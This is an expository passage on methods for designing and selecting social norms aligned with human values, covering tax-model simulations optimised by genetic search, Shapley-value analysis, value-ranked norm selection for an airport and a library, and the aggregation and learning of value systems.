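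Under this definition, a norm supports a value only through its consequences. In other work, the designer declares which values each norm supports. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* says that such work rarely defines the link between norms and values mathematically, and names an earlier paper by Sierra as an exception.

Montes and Sierra's method is based on *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021), which describes a value as a preference between states. For example, someone who values equal pay prefers a state in which women and men earn the same. A norm is aligned with a value if it tends to move the world to the preferred states. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) uses the same kind of definition.

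Sierra and colleagues tried this on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets nothing. They compared three norms: no tax, a flat tax of a third, and an incremental tax that takes nothing from a gain of 3, 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. They simulated 20,000 series of ten games, with players who chose at random or always made the same move.

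They also gave the players four different formulas for "equality", and the choice of formula could reverse the ranking of the norms. With the strictest, which measures the gap between the players' total gains as a share of the larger total, the incremental tax came first whenever one player always made the same move. The flat tax did no better than no tax, because taking a third from both players leaves the proportional gap unchanged. With two milder formulas, which also count the player's own gain, the three norms usually tied. With the fourth, which counts only the player's own gain, a player who always cooperated ranked no tax first and the incremental tax last.

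### The tax model

Montes and Sierra's society has 200 agents, each of which starts with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100. Ten of them are evaders, who try to avoid tax in every round. The model ranks the agents by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. Four norms, with 12 numbers between them, govern what happens next:

- **Collection** sets a tax rate for each group, as a percentage of each member's wealth.
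- **Redistribution** sets the share of the common fund that each group gets back. The five shares add up to 100%, and the members of a group split theirs equally.
- **Detection** sets the chance of catching an evader in each round. It cannot exceed 50%, because tax authorities find detection difficult.
- **The fine** sets the extra percentage that a caught evader pays on top of the evaded tax.

The fund grows by 5% before the government pays it out, and evaders get their share like everyone else. No agent can go into debt, so a caught evader never pays more than it owns. The model then sorts the agents into groups again for the next round. Each run lasts ten rounds.

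For equality, Montes and Sierra use the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. It adds up the differences in wealth between all pairs of agents and compares the total with average wealth:

Gini = Σ|x_i − x_j| / (2 × n² × average wealth)

Here x_i is the wealth of agent i, n is the number of agents, and the sum counts each pair twice. The index is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one agent has everything. The equality score is 1 − 2 × Gini. Initial wealth is spread uniformly between 0 and 100, which gives a Gini index of about a third and a starting score of about 0.33.

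Fairness means that evaders should suffer for evading. Its score is 2 × (share of evaders in the poorest group) − 1. At the start, about a fifth of the evaders are in that group by chance, so the score is about −0.60. The score can reach 1 only because the group holds 40 agents and there are just ten evaders. With 60 evaders, at most two thirds could be in the group and the score could not exceed 0.33, so the designer would have to change the formula.

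Montes and Sierra combine equality and fairness by multiplying their scores. A state that scores 0.8 for equality and 0.5 for fairness gets 0.4. If both scores are negative, they make the product negative too, because a positive result would count failing on both values as a success.

### The search

Montes and Sierra look for good rules with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates breeding:

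1. The program creates 100 sets of norms with random numbers.
2. It simulates 500 runs under each set and averages the scores.
3. It draws two sets at random and makes the better one a parent. It chooses a second parent in the same way.
4. It creates new sets whose numbers lie between those of the parents or slightly outside that range, and adjusts them so that the redistribution shares still add up to 100%.
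5. The new sets replace the old ones, except that the five best old sets take the place of the five worst new ones.
6. The program repeats steps 2 to 5 until a set scores above 0.9, until 50 generations pass without an improvement, or until it has completed 500 generations.

Each generation takes half a million simulated tax rounds. Many faster methods need an equation for how the score changes when a tax rate rises slightly, which a simulation does not provide. A genetic algorithm needs only the scores, but Montes and Sierra would accept any other suitable search. Their search can stop as soon as a set of rules scores above 0.9, so the rules they call optimal are the best it found, and better ones may exist.

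The search produced these rules, with the groups listed from poorest to richest:

| | For equality | For fairness | For both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates (%) | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 |
| Shares of the fund (%) | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 |
| Chance of detection | 44% | 45% | 31% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% | 77% |
| Alignment | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

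### Equal wealth, with the evaders on top

Under the equality rules, for example, five honest agents with wealth of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, one from the middle of each group, pay 2, 8.7, 13, 24.5 and 24.3 in tax. The fund grows from 72.5 to about 76, and the agents get back roughly 15, 17, 14, 20 and 10. The poorest agent then has 23 and the richest 76. After ten rounds, wealth across the whole society is almost equal, with a Gini index of about 0.025.

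Evaders do better than this. If the fine is a percentage of the evaded tax, as the 2021 paper's wording implies, an evader who is caught pays 161% of the tax due. But the government catches evaders only 44% of the time, so on average an evader pays 71% of what an honest agent with the same wealth would pay, and it receives the same payments from the fund. Montes and Sierra plot the agents' wealth at the end of one run, and most of the evaders are at the top.

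This barely affects the equality score. The Gini index would be the same if an evader and an honest agent exchanged fortunes, because it doesn't depend on who owns what. Ten unusually rich agents out of 200 also raise it only slightly. A person who saw the plot might object that the system rewards cheating, but the program used only the score to evaluate the tax rules.

The fairness rules put about 96% of evaders in the poorest group, even though evaders are barely more likely to be caught and the fine is lower. Montes and Sierra explain that the rules take most of the wealth of the top two groups, where undetected evaders tend to be, and give the largest share to the middle group, which consists mostly of honest agents. The poorest group pays and receives almost nothing, so an evader who falls into it stays there.

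The poorest group always has 40 members, a fifth of the society, and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 of its members are honest. Under the fairness rules, the group as a whole gets 2% of the fund. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that the rules impoverish many law-abiding citizens, but the formula has no term for how honest agents fare.

The rules computed for both values also keep money away from the poorest group. They reduce equality less because they rely more on the fine, which affects only evaders.

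### How much each norm contributes

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a team's winnings among its members. Montes and Sierra use it to work out how much each of the four norms matters, treating the norms as the team and the improvement in alignment as the winnings.

Imagine introducing the norms one at a time. Adding the fine first does nothing, since nobody gets caught, but adding it after detection may do a great deal. The Shapley value of a norm is the improvement it brings, averaged over all 24 orders in which the designer could introduce the four norms. As a formula:

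φ_i = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (Algn(S with norm i) − Algn(S))

The sum runs over every set S of norms that leaves out norm i, |S| is the number of norms in that set, and n is 4. The factor in square brackets is the proportion of orders in which exactly the norms in S come before norm i.

Montes and Sierra leave out a norm by setting its numbers to a baseline at which nothing changes. The baseline has no taxes, no detection, no fines and an equal division of the fund, which is empty.

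| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The four values in each column should add up to the total improvement over the baseline. For equality, alignment rises by 0.62, from about 0.33 to 0.95, and the published values add up to 0.61. For fairness, it rises by 1.53, from about −0.60 to 0.93, and the values add up to 1.52. Using the baselines that Montes and Sierra measured in simulation, 0.34 and −0.59, removes these small differences. In the third column, the values add up to 0.83, but alignment rises by 0.88, from −0.22 to 0.66. Rounding cannot explain a gap of 0.05, so at least one of the published figures is probably wrong.

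Nearly all of the improvement in equality among the five honest agents comes from paying the tax money out. Their Gini index is 0.32 before tax, 0.31 after it and 0.21 once they have their payments. Redistribution still has a very small Shapley value for equality, because the baseline already divides the fund equally and the value measures only what the chosen shares add to that. An equal division would have lowered the index to 0.22, so the shares that the search chose add very little. Montes and Sierra infer from the small value that wealth evens out as soon as the government collects the taxes, but this seems mistaken because the Shapley value does not measure the importance of redistribution as such.

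Collection has a value of zero in the last column, although there would be no fund without taxes. Montes and Sierra prove that a zero can be read as "no effect" only if adding a norm never lowers the alignment. They tried every combination and found that this condition holds for the equality rules but not for the other two sets. Taxes must therefore raise the alignment in some combinations and lower it in others, and the two effects cancel out.

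### Whether one set of rules can serve both values

Montes and Sierra call two values compatible to degree *d* under a set of norms if the norms' alignment with each value is at least *d*. The degree is therefore the lower of the two scores. They also ran a search for the rules that make this lower score as high as possible. The table compares those rules with the other sets and with the baseline:

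| Rules | Equality | Fairness | Combined score | Degree of compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (no taxes) | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 | −0.59 |
| For equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 | −0.28 |
| For fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| For both | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| For greatest compatibility | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

Tax rules computed to promote fairness also increase equality considerably, because taking wealth from the top groups to reach the evaders narrows the distribution. Rules computed to promote equality, however, leave fairness low. Whether the two values are compatible therefore depends on the set of rules and on the formulas that define the values, so a designer cannot conclude from the second row that equality and fairness conflict in general.

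The last set of rules has the highest fine, 85%, yet it scores lower on fairness than two others. It divides the society into two classes, one with more than 50 units of wealth and one with less, and all the evaders are in the poorer class. Montes and Sierra admit that one could argue it is not much of an improvement on the rules for both values. It gains 0.03 on equality and loses 0.14 on fairness.

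### Five values at once

Multiplying two scores fixes in advance how much of one value a designer will give up for the other. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, leave that decision until after the search. They look for every set of rules that no other set dominates, where one set dominates another if it does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. These undominated sets form the Pareto front, and someone then has to choose which trade-off to accept.

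They adapted the same tax model and gave different values to the government and the wealth groups:

- The government wants equality.
- The middle group wants fairness, in Montes and Sierra's sense.
- The richest group wants as large a share of all wealth as possible.
- The second-richest group wants to gain as much as possible from each round, relative to the size of the fund.
- The poorest group wants the lowest possible tax rate for itself.

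The second-poorest group has no values, so the researchers can see how other people's values affect it. Riad and colleagues compared four genetic algorithms, running each 30 times. With two values, three did about equally well and the fourth usually returned dominated rules. With five values, the fourth improved greatly, but MOEA/DD, one of the other three, was the most reliable. A designer therefore cannot assume that a method that works for two values is the best for five.

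With five values, some trade-offs were extreme, such as the one between equality and the wealth of the richest fifth. The rules that were best for equality brought it to almost 1 and gave the richest fifth 20% of the wealth, while the rules that were best for the richest fifth gave it 99.9% and lowered equality to −0.60. Other values hardly conflicted. For example, the second-richest group could gain nearly as much as possible while the poorest paid no tax.

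The fairness results are hard to interpret because Riad and colleagues report scores as high as 7, although their formula cannot exceed 1. In their search over equality and fairness alone, the rules with the highest fairness score also had almost perfect equality, whereas Montes and Sierra found no rules that scored above 0.74 on both. Riad and colleagues attribute this to the small number of evaders. Without knowing what a fairness score of 7 means, readers cannot tell whether Riad and colleagues found better rules or measured something else.

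Three of the five values are also closer to interests. Schwartz describes a value as something that holds across situations, but a low tax rate for one's own group is a demand within a particular system. Agents also change groups, and one that moves from the poorest group to the richest stops wanting low taxes for the poor and starts wanting more wealth for the rich.

In a later version of the paper, Riad and colleagues let the agents choose from the Pareto front by voting. Each agent gives most of its weight, such as 0.8, to one number in the rules, such as a tax rate, and divides the rest among the others. It then votes for the set of rules with the highest weighted total, and the set with the most votes wins. The weights are random and apply to these numbers instead of to equality and fairness, so the vote doesn't reflect what the agents care about. Whose values should count is a separate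 problem, which researchers who choose among existing norms have studied more closely.

### When the formula misses the value

As the evaders' success under the equality rules shows, if a formula leaves out part of what people mean by a value, a search for high-scoring rules can produce ones that violate that part. Montes and Sierra accept that their formulas are only proxies. In the 2021 paper they say that letting evaders grow rich "clearly goes against our sense of what a fair tax code should produce", although their fairness formula does not account for this.

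The fairness score rises under the equality rules, from −0.59 to −0.28. It depends only on the share of evaders who are in the poorest group, which grows from about 20% to 36%. An evader in the second-poorest group lowers the score as much as an evader who is the richest agent. An official who watched only this score would conclude that the tax system had become fairer.

The combined formula has a different fault. Because it multiplies the two scores, raising one lowers the product when the other is negative. The equality rules improve both equality and fairness over the baseline, yet the combined score falls from −0.22 to −0.26 because fairness is still negative. The search for both values ended with two high scores, so the fault may not have affected its result, but it could distort the result of a search that cannot get both scores above zero.

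The equality formula also has gaps. It gives a society in which everyone has 1 unit the same perfect score as one in which everyone has 100. This doesn't matter here because taxes cannot destroy wealth in this model, but it would matter if high taxes reduced production.

Montes and Sierra reply that a program cannot measure an abstract value, so some formula is unavoidable. They add that the designer should not stop after one search. The Shapley values and compatibility figures are meant to help the designer understand how the rules work, then change the formula or the norms and search again. For example, a designer who saw the rich evaders could subtract points for every evader above the average wealth.

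This is a reasonable way to work, but it depends on the designer noticing what is wrong. The plot of final wealth revealed the rich evaders, and it was easy to read because each agent had only one important property. A model of a city would have many more outcomes, and the designer would have to know which to inspect. Montes and Sierra hope that future systems will derive the formula from the value automatically. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) addresses the related task of learning values from people's preferences. A learned formula could correct a designer's misunderstanding, but it would still be a proxy, and a search could exploit the places where it differs from the value in the same way.

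### Agents that never change their behaviour

In the tax model, honest agents always pay and evaders always try not to. No agent reacts to the rules, even though the rules give agents a motive to change. The search can set the detection rate no higher than 50% and the fine no higher than 100% of the tax. At those limits, an evader pays double the tax half the time, which averages the same as paying honestly. Under any milder rules, evasion is cheaper in the round where it happens. An agent might still pay under the fairness rules for fear of dropping into the poorest group later, but it would have little reason to under the equality rules.

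If honest agents copied the richest members of their society, as drivers do in Morales and colleagues' evolutionary model, evasion would spread and the fund would shrink. The rules that scored 0.95 with ten evaders might score much less with a hundred.

Montes and Sierra reply that they left out the agents' reasoning to keep the example simple, and that the method works with any kind of agent. They expect the best rules to depend on how the agents make decisions and on how many agents of each kind there are. This answers the objection in principle, since a designer can simulate adaptive agents and repeat the search. But the designer then needs a correct model of how the agents adapt, and a host who cannot inspect other people's agents may not have one.

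Agents may also have values of their own. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) criticises earlier work for treating values as labels on actions or states instead of as part of an agent's reasoning. It adds that researchers often forget that such an agent lives among others like it, under norms. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a good match between norms and values may not last, because members come and go and both values and norms change. Somebody therefore has to keep detecting and correcting mismatches.

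### The last state and the model behind it

Alignment depends only on the state after the tenth round. Two tax systems that both end with a Gini index of 0.1 get the same score, even if one of them leaves a third of the agents with nothing for the first eight rounds. A system that reaches equality in round ten and loses it in round eleven also scores as well as one that keeps it.

Sierra and colleagues had averaged the preferences over every step of the path, which avoids the problem only with some formulas. Their strict formula for equality scores each step by how much the gap between the players narrows. When the program adds up the steps, a widening in one round cancels an equal narrowing in another, so the total depends only on the first and last states. One of their milder formulas multiplies the equality of each new state by the player's gain in that step, so the route affects the total.

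Montes and Sierra defend their choice as the view of a policy-maker with long-term targets, who cares where the society ends up. In the 2022 paper they add that a designer could score every state along the path and take the average or the minimum. The minimum would be better where a temporary disaster is unacceptable, for example if the agents were people who had to eat in every round.

Averaging over runs can hide a similar problem. Rules that score 1 in half the runs and 0 in the rest have the same alignment as rules that always score 0.5. A government can try a policy on a country only once, so it might well prefer the steadier rules.

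All these scores also depend on the simulator. In the tax model, the fund always grows by 5%, and agents have no income except their payments from it, so a 72% tax cannot discourage anyone from working or lead them to move abroad. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that the number of evaders, ten, is arbitrary. They do not present the model as a reliable picture of tax policy, and its tax rates are not policy advice.

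They also expect the search to need much more computation as models grow, because every added parameter enlarges the range of possible rules and every candidate needs hundreds of simulated runs. Applying the method to real policy, which they name as future work, requires a simulator detailed enough to be credible and fast enough to run millions of times. Someone must also test the simulator's predictions against what people do, since the search will favor rules that score well even when the score results from a mistake in the simulator or a gap in the formula.

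## Choosing among existing norms by the values they support

Montes and Sierra's search can try any tax rate, but rule-makers often start with a list of proposals and must choose which to adopt. By November 2017, for example, French citizens had proposed 1,411 articles of law in 11 consultations on the website Parlement et Citoyens. Serramia and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a program could help a government choose among them. Their method selects the norms that best support a society's values. The decision-maker states beforehand which values each norm supports, so the method needs no simulation.

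### What the decision-maker has to declare

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, illustrate the task with border control at an airport. They consider seven candidate norms:

1. Everyone may cross the border freely.
2. Everyone must show an identity card.
3. Everyone must show a passport.
4. Everyone must pass a security check.
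5. Everyone must fill in a customs form.
6. Foreign travellers must fill in a customs form.
7. Local travellers must fill in a customs form.

The decision-maker first states how the norms are related. Free crossing is incompatible with each of the other six, because an airport cannot let people cross freely and also demand something of them. The identity card and the passport are substitutable, since either will do. The customs form for everyone generalises the forms for foreigners and for locals.

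A set of norms is sound if it contains no conflicts and no redundancy. A sound set cannot require both documents, or impose the form on everyone and again on foreigners. It also cannot include both the norm for foreigners and the norm for locals, because the general norm already covers both groups.

The decision-maker then ranks the values and states which ones each norm promotes or demotes. Here, free crossing promotes free movement and the other six norms promote safety. The link does not have to be measurable. In the 2018 paper, for example, a norm of wearing dark clothes at a funeral promotes respect.

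### Adding up scores

In the 2018 version, the decision-maker rates each norm against each value, from −1 (totally demotes it) to 1 (totally promotes it). The program turns the ranking of values into numbers by giving each value a larger number than the combined total of the values directly below it. If safety is worth 1 and free movement 2, a passport check that fully promotes safety and half demotes free movement scores 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.

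Values are one of three criteria. The program also prefers norms that represent many of the proposals, so a general norm gets credit for the specific ones it covers, and it prefers sets that cost little to put into effect. For any set with at least one norm in it, the program calculates:

score = w_r × representation + w_c × (1 − cost / budget) + w_v × value support

The program first scales representation and value support so that they are comparable. The decision-maker chooses the three weights, which add up to 1. The program then searches for the highest-scoring sound set within the budget. Each norm has a variable that is 1 if the set includes the norm and 0 if not, so the incompatibility of two norms can be written as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.

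This problem is NP-hard, so it is at least as hard as finding one of Shoham and Tennenholtz's useful laws. Even so, standard software on an ordinary desktop computer solved the hardest cases in about 7 seconds with 1,000 norms and 280 seconds with 5,000. Incompatible norms slowed the search, while generalisations sped it up, because choosing a general norm rules out the more specific norms it covers. Adding randomly assigned values made little difference, raising the median time with 5,000 norms from 199 to 227 seconds.

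Supplying the information is likely to take much longer than the calculation. The tests with 5,000 norms used about 150 values, so a real decision-maker could have to provide about 750,000 ratings and also identify the relations between norms. Serramia and colleagues generated these inputs automatically and set every rating to 1.

If a society considers two values equally important, the 2018 version randomly chooses one to treat as more important. This avoids ties between sets of norms, but the norms a society adopts can then depend on chance.

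### From a ranking of values to a ranking of norms

The 2020 paper criticises the earlier version for requiring numbers that decision-makers don't have. It also shows that adding up scores can contradict the ranking of values. Suppose the airport's society prefers free movement, worth 2, to safety, worth 1. Free crossing scores 2, while the three safety norms (the passport, the security check and the customs form) score 1 each. Together they score 3, so they are chosen over free crossing even though society prefers free movement.

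This comparison counts only promotion. If each safety norm also fully demoted free movement, each would score 1 − 2 = −1, and the 2018 method would choose free crossing. The problem remains when norms that promote a minor value do not demote the major one.

The 2020 version asks only for a ranking of values and a list of the values that each norm promotes. Serramia and colleagues demonstrate it on an abstract case with three norms and two values. To give the case some content, imagine a library that ranks privacy above security. One proposed rule is to delete loan records when a book comes back, which promotes privacy. Another is to keep the records for a year, which promotes security and is incompatible with deleting them. The last is to check readers' bags at the exit, which also promotes security. The program proceeds as follows:

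1. **From values to groups of norms.** Privacy ranks above security, so the group of norms that supports privacy (deletion) ranks above the group that supports security (retention and bag checks).
2. **From groups to single norms.** Deletion ranks first, and retention and bag checks tie for second place. If a norm supports several values, the program compares it with others on the highest value first and then on the next, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second.
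3. **From single norms to sets.** The program counts how many first-place norms each set contains. If two sets are equal, it compares their second-place norms.
4. **Soundness.** It discards sets that contain incompatible or redundant norms and picks the best of the rest.

| Set of rules, best first | First-place norms | Second-place norms | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, retention and bag checks | 1 | 2 | No |
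| Deletion and retention | 1 | 1 | No |
| Deletion and bag checks | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Deletion | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Retention and bag checks | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Retention, or bag checks | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| No rules | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The library should therefore delete its records and check bags.

Ranking every set of norms quickly becomes impractical, since the seven airport norms alone give 128 sets. Serramia and colleagues prove that the program can find the same answer by giving each norm a suitable weight and maximising the total. Each second-place norm in the library gets a weight of 1, and deletion gets 3, one more than the second-place norms combined. The weights come from the ranking, so the decision-maker doesn't have to choose them.

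With free movement ranked first, the method selects only free crossing for the airport. With safety ranked first, the paper gives two equally good answers, which combine the security check and the general customs form with either the identity card or the passport. Its constraints allow four more, because a form only for foreigners or only for locals also counts as one safety norm. The method therefore ranks treating all travellers alike no higher than singling out one group. The 2018 version could favour the general norm through its representation score.

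The strict ranking also lets a norm that does a little for the top value outweigh any number of norms that do a great deal for the next one, so an airport that slightly preferred free movement would abolish every check. This version also ignores demotion, so adding a norm always counts as an improvement. Bag checks intrude on readers' privacy, the library's most important value, yet the method adds them because they promote security. Serramia and colleagues left demotion for future work.

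### Deriving the link from judgements of actions

In 2023 the researchers reintroduced demotion and changed what the decision-maker has to declare. They drew on the idea from ethics that a norm promotes a value if it requires actions that are praiseworthy under that value or forbids actions that are blameworthy under it. The decision-maker therefore judges actions, and a formula uses those judgments to calculate how far each norm promotes each value.

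For each value, the decision-maker gives two scores between −1 and 1, one for doing the action and one for not doing it. An action cannot be praiseworthy both to do and to leave undone. The formula is:

promotion by an obligation = (score for doing − score for not doing) / 2

A prohibition gets the obligation's number with the opposite sign. A permission gets a fraction of the obligation's number, and the decision-maker chooses the fraction.

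In one example, agents in a game find rubbish in their way. Their society ranks civility, worth 2, above timeliness, worth 1. Putting the rubbish in a bin scores 0.8 for civility and not doing so scores 0, so an obligation to bin it promotes civility by 0.4. Binning it also takes time, which counts against timeliness. In this example, permissions count as much as obligations, and no two of the norms are compatible.

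| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Total (2 × civility + timeliness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must bin rubbish in their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Agents must bin all the rubbish they see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Agents may kick rubbish out of their way | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The method picks the obligation to clear rubbish from one's own path. The stricter obligation promotes civility slightly more but takes too much time.

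The formula keeps the declarations consistent, so a decision-maker who says that an obligation to recycle promotes a value can no longer say that a ban on recycling promotes it too. People who disagree about a norm can also trace the disagreement to a particular action and value. But this version goes back to adding up numbers, so several norms for a minor value can outweigh one for a major value.

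### Declared and measured links

All three versions score a norm before anyone has tried it, whereas Montes and Sierra score the state that a simulated society reaches under it. The decision-maker has to know what a norm is for and how people judge the actions it regulates in order to declare a link between the norm and a value. Measuring that link in a simulation requires the designer to have a model of how agents will behave and a formula for the value.

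A declaration can be wrong because a norm doesn't achieve its purpose. A legislator might declare that a heavy fine for tax evasion promotes fairness, and norm selection would give the fine full credit even if the chosen set contained no norm on detecting evaders. The program adds up or counts norms one at a time and represents only conflict and overlap between them, so it can't represent two norms that work only together.

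Measurement would reveal that failure, but it can miss whatever its formula leaves out, as it did with the rich tax evaders. Declarations are also easier to challenge, because anyone can read a list of them and dispute an entry without understanding a model.

Whether declarations or simulation work better depends on the value and on what people know. Respect at a funeral depends largely on what the mourners take the clothes to mean, so a declaration suits it. Equality of wealth depends on the combined effect of many transactions, which people predict badly, so simulation suits it better. A government could also use both, using declarations to select a few promising sets of norms and then simulating those.

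### Whose values count

The airport example assumes that society has one ranking of values and that the authority knows it. The authority also supplies the candidate norms, which the method assumes are acceptable. The method cannot select a norm the authority did not list, however well that norm would serve society's values.

In 2023 the researchers took their rankings from the European Values Study, a survey. They compared religion with permissiveness and considered norms on justified divorce and on adoption by homosexual couples. The method recommended permitting both in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania. The researchers meant this to illustrate how to use the data, but it also shows the risk of relying on average opinion. An Albanian who needed a divorce could not get one because other people disapproved, and the method has no protection for such minorities.

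People who rank values the same way may still disagree about which options support those values. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of friends choosing between a private car and car sharing. One rates the private car as much safer, while another, who considers himself a bad driver, rates sharing as safer. A full description of a person's value system therefore includes both the weight they give each value and how well they think each option supports it.

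Lera-Leri and colleagues developed a way to combine many such descriptions into one. As Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues explain, the method finds the value system closest to everyone's, and a parameter *p* determines how closeness is measured. At *p* = 1 the method is utilitarian and minimises the total distance from all the individuals' value systems, while at *p* = ∞ it is egalitarian and minimises the distance from the furthest one.

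In an invented example, three people divide their concern between safety and free movement, giving safety weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0.

| Method | Weight of safety | Weight of free movement | Total distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (*p* = 1) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Egalitarian (*p* = ∞) | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

The distances are for the weight of safety. The utilitarian method ranks free movement first, so the 2020 version of norm selection would open the border. With everyone's views unchanged, the egalitarian method ranks safety first, so the airport keeps its checks.

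Each method ignores something that seems relevant. The utilitarian weight would still be 0.4 if the person at 1.0 gave safety only 0.5. The egalitarian weight would still be 0.65 if a hundred more people joined at 0.4. The egalitarian method also rewards exaggeration, since the person at 0.3 could pull the result down to 0.5 by claiming to give safety no weight at all. Somebody has to choose *p*, which is itself a judgement about fairness.

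### Agreement without a central aggregator

A compromise may represent nobody well if people fall into distinct camps. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues therefore let people form several groups, each with its own agreement. Each person, represented by a software agent, has a value system and a tolerance, which limits how different others can be if the two are to negotiate. No central program collects everybody's values. The procedure works like this:

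1. Each agent links to others whose weights and ratings fall within both parties' tolerances.
2. It moves its own weights and ratings a little towards those of its neighbours, while a second adjustment pulls it back towards where it started. This pull weakens over time so that the group can settle.
3. It drops neighbours who are now too far away and adds others who have come within range.
4. The agents repeat the second and third steps until each connected group shares one value system.

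People resist changes most on the values they care about most. If the agreed rating differs by *d* from a person's own, that person loses (*d* / (1 − *w*))², where *w* is the weight they give the value. If two of the friends rate the private car's safety at 3 and their group settles on 4, the one who gives safety a weight of 0.6 loses 6.25, and the one who gives it 0.3 loses about 2.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tried this on data from 876 people whom the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân had consulted about energy policy in 2020. Earlier researchers had estimated each participant's value system from their choices and stated reasons. With the strictest tolerance, the participants formed 45 groups, many with only one member. Looser tolerances gave eight groups, then three, then one.

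The researchers considered eight groups the best balance. The groups wanted very different things. For example, becoming the sustainable energy provider for the entire Netherlands was one group's first choice and another's last, a disagreement that a single compromise would have hidden.

They repeated the exercise with 36 European countries, using the survey questions on religion, divorce and adoption. The countries formed 11 groups, two or one, depending on the tolerance. With two groups, Italy, Portugal and most of Eastern Europe were in the one that gave more weight to religion, and most of Western Europe was in the other. But treating each country as one agent hides the disagreements inside it.

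In both studies, people were closer to their group's agreement than to the single compromises produced by Lera-Leri and colleagues' method. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an agreement within a smaller group of similar people will nearly always fit its members better, and a separate group for each person would fit perfectly. The researchers also measured fit with the same formula that the new procedure maximises, whereas Lera-Leri and colleagues' method minimises other distances. On the energy data, the egalitarian compromise spared people the worst results when it combined their ratings of the options, but most people did less well than under the new procedure.

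The trials did not test the decentralised part very hard either. Every agent could find every other agent at each step, and the researchers set the tolerances themselves, based on the distances between participants. The procedure also checks only the current distance between neighbours, not how far each has moved from its original position, so a series of small concessions could take someone beyond the limit they first set.

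Separate agreements suit decisions that can differ between groups. A municipality can put solar panels in one district and a battery in another, but it has only one position on supplying the whole country with energy. For a decision like that, the eight groups still have to vote or bargain.

### Learning values from choices

Few people can state the weight they give to each value. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* describes a method that infers these weights from people's choices. The researchers used data from a Swiss study in which 388 train travellers each made nine choices between two routes that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains.

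The method assumes that all travellers share an understanding of three values (saving time, saving money and comfort) but weigh them differently. A route's score for a group is the sum of its scores on the three values, each multiplied by the group's weight. The higher route A's score is compared with route B's, the more likely the group is to prefer it:

chance of preferring A = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

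For example, scores of 2 and 1 give a chance of about 73%. The program assigns each traveller to the group whose weights best match that traveller's choices, adjusts the weights to fit the new members, and repeats. It also changes some groups at random to avoid settling too early on a poor solution.

A single value system matched 80.7% of a traveller's choices on average, compared with 81.5% for two groups and 84.5% for three. Two groups scored better than three on the researchers' combined measure of fit and distinctness, but they preferred three because adding the second group had improved the match so little.

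| Main value of the group | Travellers (average over ten runs) | Choices matched | Who was over-represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 86.5% | No strong pattern |
| Saving time | 88 | 79.7% | Business travellers |
| Saving money | 38 | 81.6% | People on shopping trips |

The program had no information about the purpose of the trips, so the match with business and shopping suggests that it found real differences between travellers. It is less certain that these are differences in values. People in the group that saved money also had lower incomes and less access to a car, and may have chosen cheap trains because they couldn't afford others.

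The researchers assumed, without asking the travellers, that a shorter journey saves time, a lower fare saves money, and a route is more comfortable if it has fewer changes and more frequent trains. In 28% of cases a route was better on only one of these two comfort features, and the program could rank either route as more comfortable. The researchers suspect that the program exploited this freedom when it put 99% of the single value system's weight on comfort. Some of what was labelled comfort may therefore be other factors that explained people's choices.

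A model that ignored values matched 96.4% of the choices, but its scores agreed with the researchers' definitions of the three values in only about half the comparisons or fewer. It would be the better model for a company that only wants to predict which train people will take, but a rule-maker could not use it to justify a norm by the values that norm promotes, because its scores don't represent anything people would recognise as comfort or saving time.

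*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from single choices to sequences of actions. Agents compare two whole sequences, both overall and on each value separately. From these comparisons, the program learns a shared meaning for the values, a set of weights for each group, and a way of acting that suits each group's weights.

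## City policies, hospital protocols and fire brigades judged by their values

Researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona have applied these methods with the help of experts from charities, a hospital and a fire brigade. They simulated how city policies affect inequality, designed a study to learn what doctors mean by four ethical principles, and built a simulation for training firefighters. But the researchers do not report in any of their papers that an organisation adopted or changed a norm because of the work.

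### Policies that discriminate against the poor

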